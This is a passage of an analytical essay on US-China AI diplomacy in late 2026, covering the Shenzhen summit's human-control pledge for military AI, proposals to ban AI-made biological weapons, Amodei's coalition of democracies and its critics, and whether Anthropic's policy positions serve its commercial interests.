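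EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the U.S. and Chinese governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Still, a channel without rules can be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms nine years later.

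### From Shenzhen to the November round

On 10 November Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This exchange partly matches the companies' second request. Both governments would discuss how to test, but neither would have to adopt the other's method or hold back a model that failed. The exchange is also consistent with Kratsios's position, since he had told the Council that it should share best practices.

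Relations between the US and China over technology got worse during the same weeks. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for more cooperation on AI on 13 November and objected to treating too many subjects as security matters. Three days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

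Trump and Xi met anyway, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

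By then Trump had softened his language, at least about China. "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes," he said after the summit, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). VOA reports that he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He seems willing to make rules with one powerful rival but not through an institution where many countries have a say. This favours banning AI-made biological weapons through a joint statement by the two countries rather than a treaty or a Council resolution.

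None of the reported results from Shenzhen concerned biological weapons. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November. It is not yet clear whether the round took place as planned or whether biology came up. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency shortly afterward.

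### Whether rivals can agree

In his July post on open-weight models, Amodei wrote that China might accept safety tests, at least for biological weapons, because it too has an interest in preventing such weapons. The premise is sound because an engineered epidemic would spread across borders, and a government with a large army and nuclear weapons has little to gain from terrorists acquiring a pathogen.

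But China could want every dangerous model tested and still prefer that American companies bear the cost. It might also suspect that the tests would reveal its developers' methods, or that Washington would design the standard so that Chinese models fail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures come from a competitor and don't rule out private testing, but they suggest that the shared interest hasn't yet led to much public testing in China.

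Amodei also wants to keep China behind in AI. Quartz reports that in the same July post, he called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which he considers the most direct way to stop rival states from building more powerful AI. In his June essay, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety standards, and their police and intelligence services would work together against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI. Countries that met the coalition's standards could join later, and Amodei wrote that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join."

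Anthropic's case for combining a lead with cooperation runs roughly as follows:

1. Computing power is the most important input to frontier AI, and American and allied companies have far more of it. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.
2. Tighter export controls, and measures against copying American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.
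3. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.
4. With a large lead, the United States could afford to be careful and would have more influence over safety in China.

The third step is plausible, and it explains why Anthropic doesn't see export controls and safety talks as opposites. The fourth step is weaker. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused terms that it thought would keep it inferior. The two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal. A government that is behind may see a safety rule as a way to keep it behind. This objection applies strongly to limits on the pace of AI development but much less to a ban on biological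 weapons, which would not take away any legitimate capability from the weaker side.

States can also embargo a rival while negotiating with it. Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, including in 1972, when both sides signed the Biological Weapons Convention. On a smaller scale, the new chip limits in autumn 2026 didn't prevent the Shenzhen meeting three days later. But that meeting produced an unwritten understanding, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Convention. Rivals can agree on a prohibition fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to let each other check compliance. A government that believes its rival is trying to cripple its industry will be especially reluctant to admit inspectors to its data centres.

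Jordan Ryan, a former senior UN official, criticized the coalition three days after Amodei's essay appeared. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), he welcomes the proposal to let governments block dangerous models, but he thinks Amodei's nuclear comparison misses its main lesson, which is that nuclear rivals built institutions that included one another. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

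Ryan says any system for managing such risks needs verification, which requires seeing what happens where the danger is, and that may be outside the coalition. He says it also needs legitimacy, so the countries expected to follow the rules must help write them. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and would suffer badly in an epidemic.

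He proposes a General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, in which the most exposed countries would have a central role in setting standards for tests and reports. Arms control experts would design checks that can work between governments that distrust each other. Finally, a body with wider membership than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

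Ryan acknowledges that governments tried for years to design inspections for biological weapons and failed in 2001, but he replies that difficulty is a reason to start early. That is a fair answer to the technical problem but not to the political one, which is that his last step would give an international body the kind of power that Trump and Kratsios reject. The nuclear precedent is also less inclusive than he suggests, because the IAEA's full safeguards don't apply to the recognised nuclear powers.

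The Australia Group shows that a coalition can do useful work without its rivals. Since 1985 this informal group of mostly Western countries, which includes neither China nor Russia, has coordinated export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The controls have made purchases harder for secret weapons programmes. They have also caused the resentment that Ryan predicts, because some developing countries see the group as a cartel that denies them peaceful technology. An AI coalition would face another problem, because controls on equipment can't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model.

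By September Amodei had moved partway towards Ryan's position, asking a Council that includes China and Russia for an agreement that every country could support. He still supported export controls. His position now amounts to competing with China over AI in general while cooperating against a few shared dangers, and Bessent's is close to it. Bessent told CNBC that keeping humans in charge of military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead".

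### The companies' motives

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested in July that Anthropic was citing safety to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei denied this. The charge became harder to dismiss when Anthropic went public. It had done so by 21 November, according to a headline alongside The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*.

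Selling shares could lead a company to say more about danger or less. Warning that a product might threaten humanity also advertises its power, and investors may pay more for a company that rules protect from new rivals. But strict tests can delay products and an agreed slowdown would reduce growth, and neither helps the share price. Ryan, who criticises much of Amodei's plan, sees the call for binding rules as going against a developer's strong commercial interest in avoiding regulation.

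The charge is strongest for export controls and limits on distillation, which would directly weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Quartz reports that Anthropic complained to the US Senate about what it called "the largest known distillation attack", which it blamed on Alibaba. Mandatory testing is a mixed case, because it would cost Anthropic money but cost a smaller rival a larger share of its revenue. The ban on AI-made biological weapons would give Anthropic almost no advantage, but the company would also give up very little, so asking for the ban isn't strong evidence of sacrifice.

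Chip controls may be wise even if Anthropic profits from them. Companies' motives matter more in choosing the tests, interpreting doubtful results and deciding what the public may read, and they are a good reason to keep the companies out of those decisions.

The companies' main defence against the charge of hypocrisy is that one firm can't bind the others. "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," Amodei told the Council. This defence is strong for biological misuse, because an attacker can choose which model to use. If four of five companies with equally capable models block harmful requests and the fifth doesn't, the public gains very little protection. Only a rule that also covers the fifth company would solve this problem.

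The defence doesn't cover everything a company might do alone. Anthropic could, for example, let SecureBio publish as freely as METR, and competitors would gain little from it. A company can also delay its own release when its safeguards are weak, as Amodei has promised to do.

Anthropic doesn't attribute its speed only to pressure from rivals, which makes that pressure a weaker excuse for racing. Its May paper treats a large American lead as a goal, and a company at the frontier contributes to that lead by moving fast. Bessent made the same argument for the government after Shenzhen, saying that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier". Anthropic and the government can each cite the other's position as a reason to keep going, and a Chinese developer or official can cite both.
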